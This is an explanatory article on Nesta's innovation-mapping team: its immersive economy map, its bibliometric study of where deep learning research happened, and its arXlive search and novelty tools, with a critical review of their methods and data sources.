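# Nesta's data science team and its open-source innovation mapping tools

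## What was Nesta's innovation mapping team, and what did it want to measure?

Nesta is a British foundation that supports innovation. Parliament created it in 1998 with an endowment from the National Lottery, and it became an independent charity in 2012. In the late 2010s, a small team of data scientists at Nesta used large new data sources, text analysis and visualisation to show where new technologies and industries were emerging and who was involved. They called this innovation mapping. For example, the team mapped every British company whose website mentioned virtual reality.

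Nesta's *Innovation Mapping Now* is the fullest account the team gave of itself. It is undated, but it describes 2018 as past and the EU's Horizon Europe research programme as still to come, so it was probably written in early 2019. Juan Mateos-Garcia led the team, which then had ten members. He later directed Nesta's Data Analytics Practice, the larger unit that absorbed it. Joel Klinger worked on data engineering, and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos was a data science researcher. The three also wrote the team's 2018 study of where deep learning research was happening. Nesta researchers had already mapped the UK's creative clusters in 2010, and Mateos-Garcia had helped to map the country's video games industry in 2014.

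### The gap in the official statistics

UK statisticians sort companies by industrial codes. The codes in use at the time dated from 2007 and had no category for AI, virtual reality or blockchain. A company that sold AI software to hospitals would be counted under a broader category, so nobody could count such companies or see where they clustered. Writing for Nesta in late 2017, Mateos-Garcia, Stathoulopoulos and Klinger compared this to following today's world in a newspaper from 2007. Surveys that might have filled the gap came out late. When the team wrote *Innovation Mapping Now*, the newest UK innovation survey covered 2014 to 2016.

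The usual indicators had other gaps. They counted research spending, patents and science graduates, which suits manufacturers but misses organisations such as games studios and charities. Most described whole countries, with little on regions or cities. They also measured each organisation separately, so a civil servant could not use them to find out which universities worked with which firms.

The team argued that these gaps needed filling because governments' goals had changed. Economists had long justified public support for innovation by market failure, in which companies spend too little on research because others share the benefit. The state responds with a tax credit, and a survey of research spending gives it roughly the evidence it needs. A later justification was system failure, in which universities and industry have poor contact. The remedy was collaborative grants, and the evidence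 came from surveys of collaboration. Nesta held that by the late 2010s governments had begun to worry about "emergence failure", in which a useful technology stalls because the skills, standards or partners it needs never come together. A government that wants to use AI against chronic disease has to find out which techniques exist, who works on them and which of those people have never met, and it can't learn much of this from total research spending.

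More than twenty governments had a national AI strategy by then, so there was real interest. It is unclear whether better maps would lead to better decisions, and the team conceded that policymakers had been slow to use them.

### How a project ran

Most projects went through four stages. During scoping, which took about 20 per cent of the work, the team read the literature and asked officials which questions they could not answer with their existing evidence. During piloting (25 per cent), it quickly tested data sources, partly to find their faults before committing many resources to them. For the European Innovation Scoreboard, the EU's regular comparison of its members, the team tested data scraped from crowdfunding sites. During scaling (25 per cent), it extended successful pilots to more countries or technologies. During reporting (30 per cent), it produced the charts, open datasets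 and published code.

The team also set out its values. It wanted to answer policymakers' questions rather than explore new datasets for their own sake. It would be pragmatic about combining untested data with official statistics, and eclectic in checking results against several sources and with people who knew the field. It would publish its tools so that others could repeat the work. The last value, "human-centric", meant training officials to use the results.

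### The map of the immersive economy

*The immersive economy in the UK* (Mateos-Garcia, Stathoulopoulos and Thomas, 2018) is the clearest example of the method. Immerse UK, an industry network, commissioned the study to find out how many British companies worked with "immersive" technologies, meaning virtual, augmented and mixed reality and devices that simulate touch. The government agency Innovate UK funded it.

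The team began with data from Glass, a start-up whose software reads company websites. It drew up a list of keywords from the websites of Immerse UK's members and from the text of immersive technology meetups. Just under 2,000 organisations in Glass's data used those words. Because a keyword on a website shows little about a company's size or how much of its business is immersive, the consultancy MTM London surveyed the companies, and 278 answered.

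The team used those answers to train several models to predict a company's employment, turnover and involvement in immersive work. The models drew on data the team had for every company, whether or not it had replied: the size of its website, the number of links in and out, the number of staff profiles, which of the 50 most common words in the whole collection appeared on its pages, and its sector and location from Companies House, the public register. The team tested the models by three-fold cross-validation, training them on two thirds of the data and checking their predictions on the remaining third, in rotation. The best performer was a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting which category something falls into, with a penalty that reduces the weight of unhelpful variables to zero. The team ran it 100 times on the companies that had not replied and assigned each one the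 category predicted most often. It then gave each company a typical headcount and turnover for its category, but used actual figures from Companies House for the largest firms where it could.

The result was just over 1,000 "specialists", companies that earned more than half their turnover from immersive products. Together they employed about 4,500 people and sold £660 million a year. Scaling up the survey responses would have given more than 10,000 people and more than £800 million. The difference implies that the model estimated the companies that didn't respond to be smaller, or less focused on immersive work, than those that did. This is plausible, and correcting for it is a good reason to use a model.

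Still, the estimates are based on a small sample. About one company in seven replied, so each round of cross-validation trained on roughly 185 companies, and the technical annex gives no error rate for the chosen model. The report's other headline figure, the almost 500,000 people employed by companies with some lesser involvement, needs even more caution because those companies included some of the country's largest retailers and energy firms. Mateos-Garcia and colleagues acknowledged that immersive work would usually be a small part of what these firms did. In November 2019, CAMERA's *The Immersive Economy in the UK 2019 report* (2019) put the number of active specialists at around 1,250, which is at least broadly similar to the report's own estimate.

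### Topic models, embeddings and the research databases

The immersive project also used, on a small scale, two text methods that recur in the team's work on AI. One is the topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and scores each document on each set. The topics aren't chosen in advance; a person names the sets afterwards. The team ran a topic model on the keywords that 3,000 British technology groups used to describe themselves on Meetup, a website for organising events. Immersive technology was the top-scoring topic for 43 of the groups and a lesser interest for another 68.

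A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The team used the program word2vec to build one from the descriptions of about 74,000 publicly funded research projects. In it, "augmented reality" lay near "virtual reality" and "mixed reality", so a search for one term could also find projects that used the others. Given a query, the system found the 20 nearest terms, dropped the very common and very rare ones, and looked for projects that mentioned any of the rest. It took the project with the most matches as the best result and ranked the others by their similarity to it, using a related program that represents whole documents as numbers. The search found 253 immersive projects worth about £160 million.

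To study AI research, the team needed data on papers and the institutions behind them. Suppose a researcher at Cardiff University trains a neural network to find tumours in scans. She uses deep learning, the technique behind most AI advances since about 2012, in which a network has many layers and each works on the output of the one before. She posts her paper as a preprint, before any journal has reviewed it, on arXiv, an open online archive that AI researchers use widely. The Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), a database of papers, lists her institution and the number of later papers that cite hers. The Global Research Identifier Database (GRID), a public list of research institutions, gives Cardiff University's location and classifies it as an educational body. CrunchBase, a commercial directory of technology companies, shows how many start-ups work nearby, so the team can compare research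 with business activity.

Someone still has to decide which papers are about AI, and they can make two kinds of mistake: including papers that aren't about AI and missing papers that are. Suppose 20 out of 100 papers are about AI, and an algorithm labels 16 papers as AI, 12 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its AI labels that are correct, is 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of the AI papers that it found, is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Stricter keywords tend to raise precision and lower recall.

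### Wales, the creative industries and Europe

Arloesiadur (2017) was an interactive dashboard for the Welsh Government that covered industry, research and technology meetups. It also suggested research partners based on an organisation's past projects, a feature Nesta likened to an online shop's recommendations. Creative Nation (2018) combined official, open and web data to show where the UK's creative industries were and how they were changing, and came with an open dataset.

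EURITO was the most ambitious of the projects and the one most closely related to AI. Nesta led it for three years under the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, with the Danish university DTU, the German institute Fraunhofer ISI and the Spanish foundation Cotec. It aimed to develop new indicators for European research policy, including measures of how emerging technologies such as AI were developing. A workshop with policymakers produced eight priority questions, which the team explored in pilots. Nesta's *D2.2 Pilots Research Results* (2018), due in February 2019, covers the findings. At the time of *Innovation Mapping Now*, the AI indicators were still in development.

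### The risks the team named

In the late 2017 post for Nesta, the team warned that a platform may represent some industries better than others. Games developers may well be more active on social media than biotech companies, so counting posts would overrepresent games. The team also asked whether a rise in London's technology meetups would reflect more activity or just a more popular Meetup website. And it worried that officials who distrust new data would never experiment with it, and so never learn when to trust it.

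*Innovation Mapping Now* expanded on these points. When a website changes its design or its users change their habits, the numbers can jump for reasons unrelated to the economy, which statisticians call a break in a time series. Spam and fake accounts can also corrupt the data. Some algorithms predict well but give no reasons that a minister could use to explain a decision in public. Some data belong to companies, so outsiders can't check the work. The immersive map had this last problem because it depended on Glass's reading of the web. Even an open and accurate result can be hard to use if, for example, it is a tangled diagram of who collaborates with whom.

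In considering ethics, the team had in mind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. Nesta accepted that public information could still be sensitive, and that obeying the law was not enough to make its use of data ethical. It promised an ethics charter and a public catalogue of its data sources, with reasons for each use. These are sensible precautions, though openness reduces some risks more than others. Publishing the code helps outsiders find bugs, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the data that arise because biotech companies post little on social media.

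### What the team became

The team's purpose changed because Nesta adopted a new strategy. Ravi Gurumurthy became chief executive at the end of 2019, and a strategy review followed. In Nesta's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2021), he and the chair, John Gieve, wrote that the foundation would achieve more with a tighter focus. From 2021 it would pursue three missions to 2030: to narrow the attainment gap between poorer children and the rest, to halve obesity, and to cut carbon emissions from homes. A "significant restructuring" accompanied the new strategy, and some teams shrank. CSaP, a policy centre at the University of Cambridge, dates the restructuring to 2019, but Nesta's accounts date it to the year to March 2021.

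Nesta had until then studied innovation and shared what it learned, but now it wanted to use its methods in its own projects. The data scientists' maps fitted the older model, because they covered other people's innovation and were made for other people's policies. The same annual report describes the data analytics team's work in Liverpool, where it was finding poor neighbourhoods more than ten minutes' walk from affordable food. Some mapping continued in a project called Innovation Sweet Spots, which compared investment, public funding, parliamentary records and news coverage to find promising technologies.

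By November 2024 Nesta had 221 public code repositories on GitHub. Of the ten it had updated most recently, three dealt with home heating and energy bills, one with children's readiness for school and one with health targets for food retailers. The others were mainly text-analysis tools and prototypes for spotting trends. In an update to its strategy, Nesta (2025) kept the three missions and decided to focus more on them. It described the change since 2021 as a move from promoting innovation to being "an active agent of change".

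George Richardson, one of the ten original members of the innovation mapping team, later became Nesta's Head of Data Science. Nesta's data scientists now work on health, the environment and the early years. They still analyse venture funding, research papers and patents with the foundation's foresight staff to find technologies relevant to its missions.

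## How did the team trace where deep learning research was done?

In the team's first study of AI research, *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) asked which countries and regions were specialising in deep learning, and why. They suspected that deep learning was a "general purpose technology", the economists' term for a technology that many industries can use and that keeps improving, like the steam engine or electricity. If so, places that were good at it might gain an advantage in many industries.

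The team took two predictions from earlier research on general purpose technologies. The first was that while a technology is new, nobody knows which design will win, so newcomers have a chance and the leading places change often, but the biggest centres pull ahead once a standard design emerges. The second was that a general purpose technology does best where its developers work close to companies that could use it, because each side can learn what the other needs. To test these predictions, the team had to find out who published deep learning papers, where they worked and which companies were nearby.

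### Matching papers to places

arXiv held over 1.3 million papers at the time. The team kept the roughly 134,000 that fell under computer science or under the machine learning category of statistics. arXiv supplied the titles, abstracts and subject labels. For the authors' institutions, the team looked up each title in MAG, which covered about 140 million documents and also supplied citation counts and publication dates.

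The team could find a paper in MAG only if its title matched exactly, and Microsoft had cleaned the titles there by rules it didn't publish. The team imitated those rules by keeping Greek and accented letters, replacing other symbols with spaces and removing double spaces. They found 90 per cent of the papers this way. Some of the others may have had different titles in MAG, and some may have been missing from it.

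MAG listed each institution's name but not its location, so the team looked up the names in GRID. It first looked for an exact match, including with GRID's alternative and foreign-language names. If that failed, it used two fuzzy matching algorithms, which score how similar two names are by counting the letters that would have to change to make them match. One ignored word order, so "University of Cardiff" could match "Cardiff University". The other looked for partial matches. For each candidate institution, the team squared the two scores, averaged them and took the square root, then chose the institution with the highest result.

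A single poor score lowers the result less under this formula than it would in a simple average. Scores of 1 and 0.2 combine to 0.72, while their average is 0.6. Klinger and colleagues, however, wrote that one poor score would greatly reduce a candidate's chances. The formula may have let in some wrong matches, and the study gives no error rate for them.

Finally, the team used the coordinates in GRID to assign each institution to a country and region. It then had about 240,000 paper-institution pairs, with a paper by authors in Cardiff and Toronto counted once for each author's institution.

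### Finding the deep learning papers

The team identified deep learning papers using a topic model called CorEx (Correlation Explanation), whereas other researchers had searched for keywords chosen in advance. The team first removed very common and very rare words from the abstracts and joined phrases such as "neural network" into single terms, which left more than 168,000 different terms. CorEx worked best with 28 topics. After reading through the lists of terms, the team found that two of the topics were clearly about deep learning.

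Each term has a weight in its topic, and an abstract's score on a topic is the sum of the weights of that topic's terms that appear in it. The team labelled a paper as deep learning if its score on either topic was at least half the weight of that topic's heaviest term. For example, if the heaviest term is "neural network", with a weight of 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. Any abstract that contains "neural network" then passes. An abstract with two terms weighted 0.12 and 0.1 also passes.

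This definition is loose enough that a paper could meet it by mentioning neural networks only to say that another method beats them. But the team wanted to follow deep learning as it spread, so it had reason to include papers that used the technique without being mainly about it. It also tried a stricter definition, which left only 1,604 papers. The researchers read a random sample from each set, found the two similarly relevant and kept the larger set. That is some evidence of good precision, but they published no figures for precision or recall. They also wrote that a higher threshold improves recall, when it would lower it.

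The text gives the total as 15,062 deep learning papers, but a table gives 15,602, alongside 115,587 other papers. Someone probably swapped two digits. The difference is small, since deep learning's share is 11.5 per cent with the first figure and 11.9 per cent with the second.

### Linking research to industry

To measure industrial activity, the team used CrunchBase, which had descriptions, sectors, founding dates and locations for 257,000 organisations. To identify which sectors were related to deep learning, it trained a classifier to predict a company's sector from its description, using the roughly 115,000 companies with the longest descriptions. A penalised logistic regression performed best, as it had in the immersive economy study.

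The team then ran the classifier on the abstracts of arXiv papers, as if each paper were a company. Since scientists and companies write differently, the team accepted only predictions that the classifier gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. The more of a subject's papers the classifier assigned to a sector, the more closely related the team considered the two.

Most of the links make sense. Deep learning was closest to data analytics, AI and software, and cryptography was related to privacy and security. However, the classifier also strongly linked game theory, which is a branch of mathematics, to the gaming industry. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that some links might reflect shared words rather than shared knowledge.

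Regions with many papers usually had many companies too, with a correlation of 0.67. But California had 15 per cent of the organisations in CrunchBase and only 7 per cent of the arXiv activity, while Chinese provinces were less visible in CrunchBase than on arXiv. Some Japanese prefectures had many papers but few listed companies. CrunchBase may cover East Asian companies less well, in which case the study would underestimate industry there.

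### Measuring specialisation

A large country will publish many deep learning papers just because it publishes many papers. To correct for this, the team used relative comparative advantage (RCA):

RCA = (the region's deep learning papers ÷ all the region's papers) ÷ (the world's deep learning papers ÷ all the world's papers)

If 60 of a region's 300 papers are on deep learning, its share is 20 per cent. The world's share is 11.9 per cent, so the region's RCA is about 1.7 and it specialises in deep learning. To screen out weak work, the team calculated RCAs only from papers cited more than the median for their year.

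RCA is a relative measure, so a country's RCA can fall even if it does much more deep learning research. If deep learning's share of a country's research rises from 4 to 12 per cent while its share of the world's research rises from 3 to 15 per cent, the country's RCA drops from 1.3 to 0.8.

### What the team found

Deep learning's share of the papers rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards. It grew in nearly every computing subject, and most of all in subjects such as computer vision. In most subjects, deep learning papers were also overrepresented among the most cited quarter. Klinger and colleagues concluded that deep learning was behaving like a general purpose technology. This is reasonable, but they looked only at branches of computing and statistics, so the results don't show whether the technique was spreading to farming or retail.

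The United States had about a third of the deep learning papers and about a third of all the others. China was the most specialised country, with a share of deep learning papers more than double its share of the others. Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the United States became more specialised after 2012. All the larger European countries except Britain and France became less specialised, and France's RCA was low throughout.

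China's RCA hardly changed after 2012, although the study's abstract describes "China's rise in AI rankings". China was already specialised before the boom, which suggests that its strength in AI began well before the government strategies of the late 2010s.

The regional results are harder to interpret. Oxfordshire's RCA rose more than sevenfold, but the county may have started with very few papers. Bavaria was the only EU region among the ten with the most deep learning papers. In a revision of the study, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019) added that London ranked lower than one might expect because their boundaries split it into its boroughs. The study treated California as a single region.

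Countries' RCAs varied widely at first and became more alike later. The ten leading countries' share of highly cited deep learning papers fell suddenly around 2012 and then rose again. The team saw this as the turbulence followed by consolidation that the first prediction described, and warned that the chance for new places to enter the field might be closing.

I'm less convinced by this part.

 

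Before 2012 there were so few deep learning papers that chance alone would have made the RCAs vary. If 3 per cent of the world's papers were on deep learning, a country with 20 papers would have an RCA of 1.7 with one deep learning paper and 3.3 with two. The leading countries' share of all computing papers on arXiv also fell and recovered, so part of the pattern may come from changes in who used the site. The finding that deep learning was more concentrated than computing as a whole is better supported, because it held in every year from 2009 to 2017.

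### Did nearby industry help?

To test the second prediction, the team took the 451 regions with the most arXiv activity and tried to predict their deep learning RCA after 2012 from their characteristics before 2012. The regression included each region's earlier RCA, its strength in related research and related industries, its total arXiv output and whether it was in China. It also included two interactions, which test whether two things matter more together than separately. One combined related research with related industry, and the other related research with all the companies in CrunchBase.

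In simpler versions of the model, related research predicted specialisation by itself, while related industry did not. When the team added the interaction between the two, the interaction was significant and related research no longer was. In the full model, a one standard deviation increase in that interaction was associated with a 0.229 standard deviation increase in later RCA. For the interaction with all companies, the figure was 0.207. Regions in China scored 1.586 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar regions elsewhere.

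The model accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between regions (R-squared 0.165), and China seems to explain most of that. In the 2019 revision, the correlation between being in China and later RCA was 0.34, which on its own would account for about 12 per cent of the variation. Adding the two interactions raised the R-squared by about two percentage points, from 0.146 to 0.165. The link between research and industry may well be real, but it would be little help in predicting which region will become the next centre of deep learning.

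The regression also does not show that nearby companies caused the research to flourish. A strong university might produce both deep learning papers and start-ups, without the start-ups contributing to the research. Klinger and colleagues accepted that skills, finance or government support could explain the link. They hoped to look next at outside events that affect industry, such as changes in regulation, which would give better evidence of cause and effect.

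The team did check this result by running the same model on other computing subjects. The combination of research and industry mattered in computer vision and machine learning, but generally not in subjects such as logic or data structures. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects growing use of arXiv. However, many computer vision papers are also deep learning papers, so the subjects aren't independent tests.

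Few of these doubts reached the team's wider audience. In *Innovation Mapping Now*, Nesta simply told policymakers that places combining AI research with relevant industries "tend to develop the strongest clusters".

### Is arXiv a fair sample?

The study assumes that arXiv papers are a good guide to industrial research. In support, Klinger and colleagues pointed out that Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei were among the most active institutions in their data. But in the 2019 revision they disclosed that they had excluded papers by researchers at multinational companies because they could not reliably assign these companies to one location. The maps therefore leave out much of the corporate research used to justify relying on arXiv, and mainly show universities, public laboratories and smaller firms.

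Differences in how often researchers post their papers on arXiv could also distort comparisons between countries. The team found that just over 55 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were on arXiv in 2017. A country's RCA stays the same if its researchers post only half their papers, as long as they do so in every subject. But it changes if deep learning researchers post a larger or smaller share of their papers than their colleagues do. If a tenth of a country's computing papers are on deep learning, and its researchers post 60 per cent of those but 30 per cent of the rest, deep learning will make up about 18 per cent of its computing papers on arXiv. This could explain some of China's apparent specialisation, though the study has no data that would settle it.

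The team mistakenly treated a match in MAG as proof that a journal or conference had published the paper. MAG also indexed preprints, so the match did little to filter out weak papers. The team's focus on highly cited papers was a better safeguard.

The main results held in the 2019 revision. The interaction between related research and related industry rose slightly, to 0.245, and the China effect was 1.584. Related industry on its own now had a significant negative association with specialisation, and the team described it as important "but not sufficient". When a journal published the study in 2021, the abstract still reported China's rise but no longer mentioned a decline in Europe.

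### The AI Index and the position today

The study's counts reached a much larger audience through the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of data on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* used Nesta's data to chart deep learning papers on arXiv and linked to the 2018 study for the method. North America published the most papers in 2018, while East Asia had caught up with Europe. Singapore, Switzerland and Israel were among the countries with many papers per person. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* again listed Nesta among its sources.

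The 2019 edition also shows how much the ranking depends on the data source. In Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work, Europe and China each had more than a quarter of the AI papers published in 2018. In MAG's data on AI journal papers, East Asia and the Pacific had 37 per cent, Europe and Central Asia 24 per cent and North America 22 per cent. These figures cover all of AI, not just deep learning, so the comparison isn't exact. But anyone who looked only at arXiv would have overestimated North America's lead in AI research as a whole.

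More recent figures support the team's view of China. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), China produced 17.8 per cent of AI publications in 2024, Europe 11.1 per cent, India 7.6 per cent and the United States 7.3 per cent. China also received 20.6 per cent of citations and Europe 19.5 per cent. The United States still contributed to more of the 100 most cited papers than any other country, but its count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41.

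These numbers cover only publications in English, and the country was unknown for 39.3 per cent of them, enough to change the order of India and the United States. The warning that newcomers might be shut out looks less certain, because Stanford HAI found that AI research was becoming more geographically spread out, even as a few organisations dominated the most advanced systems.

Publications have also become a poorer guide to what companies are doing. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Yet it built more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed basic details of some of their largest models.

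## What did arXlive do, and what could others reuse?

The 2018 study's figures went out of date as new papers reached arXiv, so Klinger and Russell Winch, a junior data engineer on the team, began building software to repeat the analysis automatically. The software grew into arXlive (pronounced "arc-live"), an open-source website for searching and monitoring arXiv.

In an early announcement, Nesta promised two web apps: a live version of the study and a tool to spot emerging technologies. It mentioned a search engine only as a possible extension. By the time Nesta introduced the site in an undated post, *Monitoring innovation in real-time*, search had become the main feature. Test settings in the code carry dates from August and September 2019, so the site probably opened around then.

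Klinger and Winch wrote in that post that people who answer for their decisions naturally resist "black-box" software, which gives results without reasons. They wanted to keep "humans in the loop", with the software finding papers and suggesting search terms and the user deciding what mattered.

### How a paper reached the site

The team ran arXlive with Luigi, a free program from Spotify that starts each task only when the tasks it depends on have finished. If a late step failed, the team could rerun it without downloading everything again.

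According to Nesta's documentation, one task first looked up the date of the last collection, and another downloaded every paper that was new or updated since then into a database. The system then added each paper's fields of study from MAG, which it queried in two ways because some information was hard to get through the usual one. Next it looked up the authors' institutions in GRID to place the paper on a map, using fuzzy matching as the 2018 study had.

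Nesta's *Routines* lists the remaining steps. The system ran the CorEx topic model, copied the papers into a search index, split their text into terms, estimated how novel each paper was and repeated the "Deep learning, deep change?" analysis. That analysis is harder to automate than it looks because the researchers had picked out the deep learning topics by hand in 2018. A new topic model may divide the subjects differently, which could change the count of deep learning papers even if the research had not changed.

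The search index used Elasticsearch, a program that records which documents contain which words. Nesta's code for loading it contains several decisions that affected what users saw. For example, it adjusted citations for a paper's age:

adjusted citations = citations ÷ ln(years since publication + 2)

In 2019, a paper with 10 citations would score 14.4 if it was published that year and 4.0 if it was published in 2009. The older paper would need about 36 citations to match the newer one's score. This is a mild correction, since a successful paper can easily collect more than that in ten years.

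The code also flagged papers from multinational companies, which the team had left out of its 2019 maps. It kept an institution only if its match with GRID scored above 0.9. But Nesta warned in its notes on the 2018 data that any match below 0.95 "could be suspicious", and that even a few matches with perfect scores were wrong. If arXlive scored matches in the same way, it probably put some papers in the wrong country.

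### HierarXy and the search for BERT before BERT

HierarXy was arXlive's search engine. An ordinary search engine looks for the user's words, which works well for someone who knows a field's vocabulary. Klinger and Winch gave the example of an official who wants papers on AI and sustainable development. The official could pair each of "AI", "machine learning" and "big data" with each of "sustainable development", "poverty" and "natural resources", but some of these nine pairs would match off-topic papers, such as one on using big data to find oil. HierarXy instead ranked papers by how close their overall context was to the original query.

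Their other example was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A user could type "BERT", limit the dates to before 2018 and find similar earlier papers, although none of them used the name.

The launch post left the mathematics of the ranking to a technical blog. However, EURITO's *D3.4 Code and Data Repositories* (2019) sets out the method used by Clio, the team's general search engine, and HierarXy may well have worked in much the same way. Clio ranked documents in five steps:

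1. It ran an ordinary Elasticsearch query and took a number of the results as "seed" documents.
2. It extracted the top keywords from the seeds.
3. It dropped any seeds that did not contain those keywords.
4. It calculated the average, or centroid, of the remaining seeds.
5. It scored every document by its similarity to that average.

Clio compared documents using TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a document and the fewer documents it appears in. The simplest version multiplies the number of times the word appears in the document by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1.6 million papers, a word found in 1,000 of them would get a multiplier of 7.4, and a word found in half of them would get 0.7. A rare word such as "graphene" counts for much more than a common one such as "results".

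This method would explain the BERT search. The seeds would be papers from 2018 onwards that mention BERT, and their other words, such as "language model" and "question answering", would lead to older papers. This would work only if the engine chose seeds from all years and applied the date limit afterwards.

Ranking papers by their similarity to an average favours typical papers. A paper that applies a technique in an unexpected way may use different words from the seeds and so rank lower.

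Still, it improved on the early version of Clio, which found related terms with a word embedding and returned every document containing any of them. In Nesta's pilot for EURITO, a search for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning" returned just under 90,000 arXiv papers, 31,000 companies and 137,000 software projects. The team acknowledged that this version gave no relevance scores, so users could not easily narrow a search to check whether their results held up. It also did not account for changes in vocabulary over time and covered only English.

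### The Keyword Factory

Klinger and Winch accepted that some users would still find HierarXy too much of a black box, or would need documents that were not on arXiv. The Keyword Factory, meant for these users, suggested further search terms that they could inspect and use in any other search engine. Someone interested in blockchain might learn to look for "smart contracts" too, and someone interested in graphene would find "gnrs", short for graphene nanoribbons.

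This tool fits better than HierarXy with the team's aim of leaving judgement to people, since users can reject a bad suggestion before it affects their results. But its suggestions came entirely from arXiv, so they reflected the language of researchers rather than companies.

### Why an unusual paper need not be important

Each paper also had a novelty score, which the team called "lolvelty". Klinger and Winch wrote that no single number could fully represent novelty, because the word can mean new, original or unusual. Their score came closest to "unusual". It measured how different a paper was from its nearest neighbours, the papers most similar to it.

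Nesta's code calculated the score from the abstracts, one paper at a time, which was slow according to its notes. It set Elasticsearch's minimum match to 0.3, which normally means a document must contain at least 30 per cent of the search terms to count as similar. Nobody could know the range of possible scores in advance, so a score meant little except in comparison with other papers' scores.

The loading code gave a novelty score of zero to withdrawn papers, comments on other papers, and papers whose title and abstract together had fewer than 400 characters. The length rule was sensible, because a two-line abstract has few words in common with anything and could look highly original. The check for withdrawn papers was crude, because it looked for the word "withdrawn" anywhere in the abstract and would also catch a study of drugs withdrawn from sale.

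A paper can be far from its neighbours without being novel. The Research on Research Institute's *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?* points out that odd jargon or an unusual mix of keywords can put a paper with a familiar idea in an empty part of the map. Even a routine study may have no close neighbours if there are few papers on its subject.

*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) proposes a remedy for this last problem. Its algorithm measures how crowded the space is around a paper and around each of its nearest neighbours, then ranks the paper among them. A paper in a sparse subject gets a high score only if it is unusually isolated for that subject. This makes comparisons between subjects fairer, but the score still measures a paper's distance from others, not its importance.

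Important papers can also get low novelty scores. A paper like BERT soon has many close neighbours because so many others imitate it. Nesta's code did not pass a date to the novelty function, which suggests that it compared each paper with later work as well as earlier work. If so, a paper that started a new field would look less novel as the field grew. Anyone who wanted to find breakthroughs would need to compare each paper only with earlier work.

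### Who used arXlive?

There is little evidence of who used the site. In the launch post, Nesta asked readers to send in their use cases but gave no visitor numbers. The clearest case of reuse is EURITO, a European project that Nesta itself led, which reused arXlive's data and had its own copy of the novelty code. By November 2019, EURITO had processed 1,598,033 arXiv papers, of which 459,371 had authors in EU countries.

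EURITO used Clio's relevance scores to compare countries. For each of 19 technologies, such as "Image Recognition AI", it added up the scores of each country's relevant papers for each year. On "AI-Optimized Hardware" in 2018, Britain scored 1, Germany 0.583, Ireland 0.446 and France 0.348. Ireland's lead over France is surprising, and an official would be wise to read some of the papers before relying on it.

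### What the team released

The team's main releases were the open dataset for Creative Nation, the code and data for the 2018 study, and three general open-source tools.

The code for the 2018 study came with the matched papers, their topic scores and the team's measures of how close each research subject was to each industry. Nesta archived the repository on 12 October 2022. People can still read and copy an archived repository, but nobody updates it, and old code often stops working as the software it relies on changes.

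Clio-lite, a smaller version of Clio, adds Clio's style of search to any Elasticsearch index. Users must supply an index of documents but don't need Nesta's data. By about November 2024, clio-lite had 40 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and nine copies, which made it the second most popular of Nesta's public repositories. Nesta has archived it too.

Rhodonite, the tool behind the planned app for emerging technologies, draws a network in which each term is a point and a line joins two terms that occur in the same document. A researcher can compare the networks for different years to see groups of terms form, merge or split. For example, "neural network" and "protein" might rarely appear together in one year and often in the next. The documentation is still online, and the library can be used without arXlive on any suitable data.

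OmniSlash sorts large datasets into groups of similar items. Klinger wrote it because the usual algorithms were too slow, or ran out of memory, when he tried to group millions of words by meaning. As he explained in Nesta's *Omnislash*, it finds the direction in which the data vary most, cuts the data in two along that direction and then repeats the process on each part. It chooses the cut with the lowest value of S:

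S = (variance on the left + variance on the right) ÷ variance between the two sides' averages

S is low when each side is compact and few points lie near the cut, so the algorithm tends to cut through gaps. It stops when it finds no more groups or the groups reach a minimum size.

Klinger reported that OmniSlash grouped his list of words in about 20 minutes instead of five hours. He compared its groups with those of other algorithms only by eye, on small artificial datasets, and admitted that it put some points in the wrong group. One of its groups of "synonyms" from Google News consisted of reporters' names. The names appear in similar contexts, but a search engine that treated them as synonyms would give strange results.

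Later releases were less complete. For a report on AI and COVID-19, Nesta let anyone download the processed data and repeat the analysis, but only people with access to its production system could update it. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) wrote that they were releasing their code and data, but the January text had "link to be added" in place of the links.

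### What happened when MAG and GRID closed

Nesta published arXlive's code, but the system was not easy to run. Nesta's *Production* says the system had to run entirely on Amazon's cloud, so an outsider would need to set up and pay for a similar arrangement. Some settings were also on Nesta's own machines. In its troubleshooting notes, Nesta invited staff who wanted the same set-up as Klinger to copy a folder from one of those machines.

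The system also depended on databases that other organisations controlled. Microsoft closed MAG at the end of 2021, and Digital Science stopped releasing GRID publicly the same year. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research run by a non-profit, took over much of MAG's role, and the Research Organization Registry (ROR) replaced GRID as the open list of institutions.

It is unclear whether the arXlive website still works. Even if it does, the original code could not add fields of study or institutions to new papers after MAG closed. Text searches could continue, since they needed only arXiv, but the maps would stop updating. A programmer could connect the system to OpenAlex and ROR, but these may classify papers and institutions differently, which could cause the kind of break in a time series that the team had warned about.

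### A map that outsiders can run

A more recent government project dealt with some of these problems before publishing its code. *UK innovation clusters* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is an online map of innovative businesses, research institutions and infrastructure. DSIT published the code in February 2026. *Paying it forward*, by myndrws, one of the developers, describes about ten months of work between deciding to publish and doing so, including code reviews, security scans and official approval.

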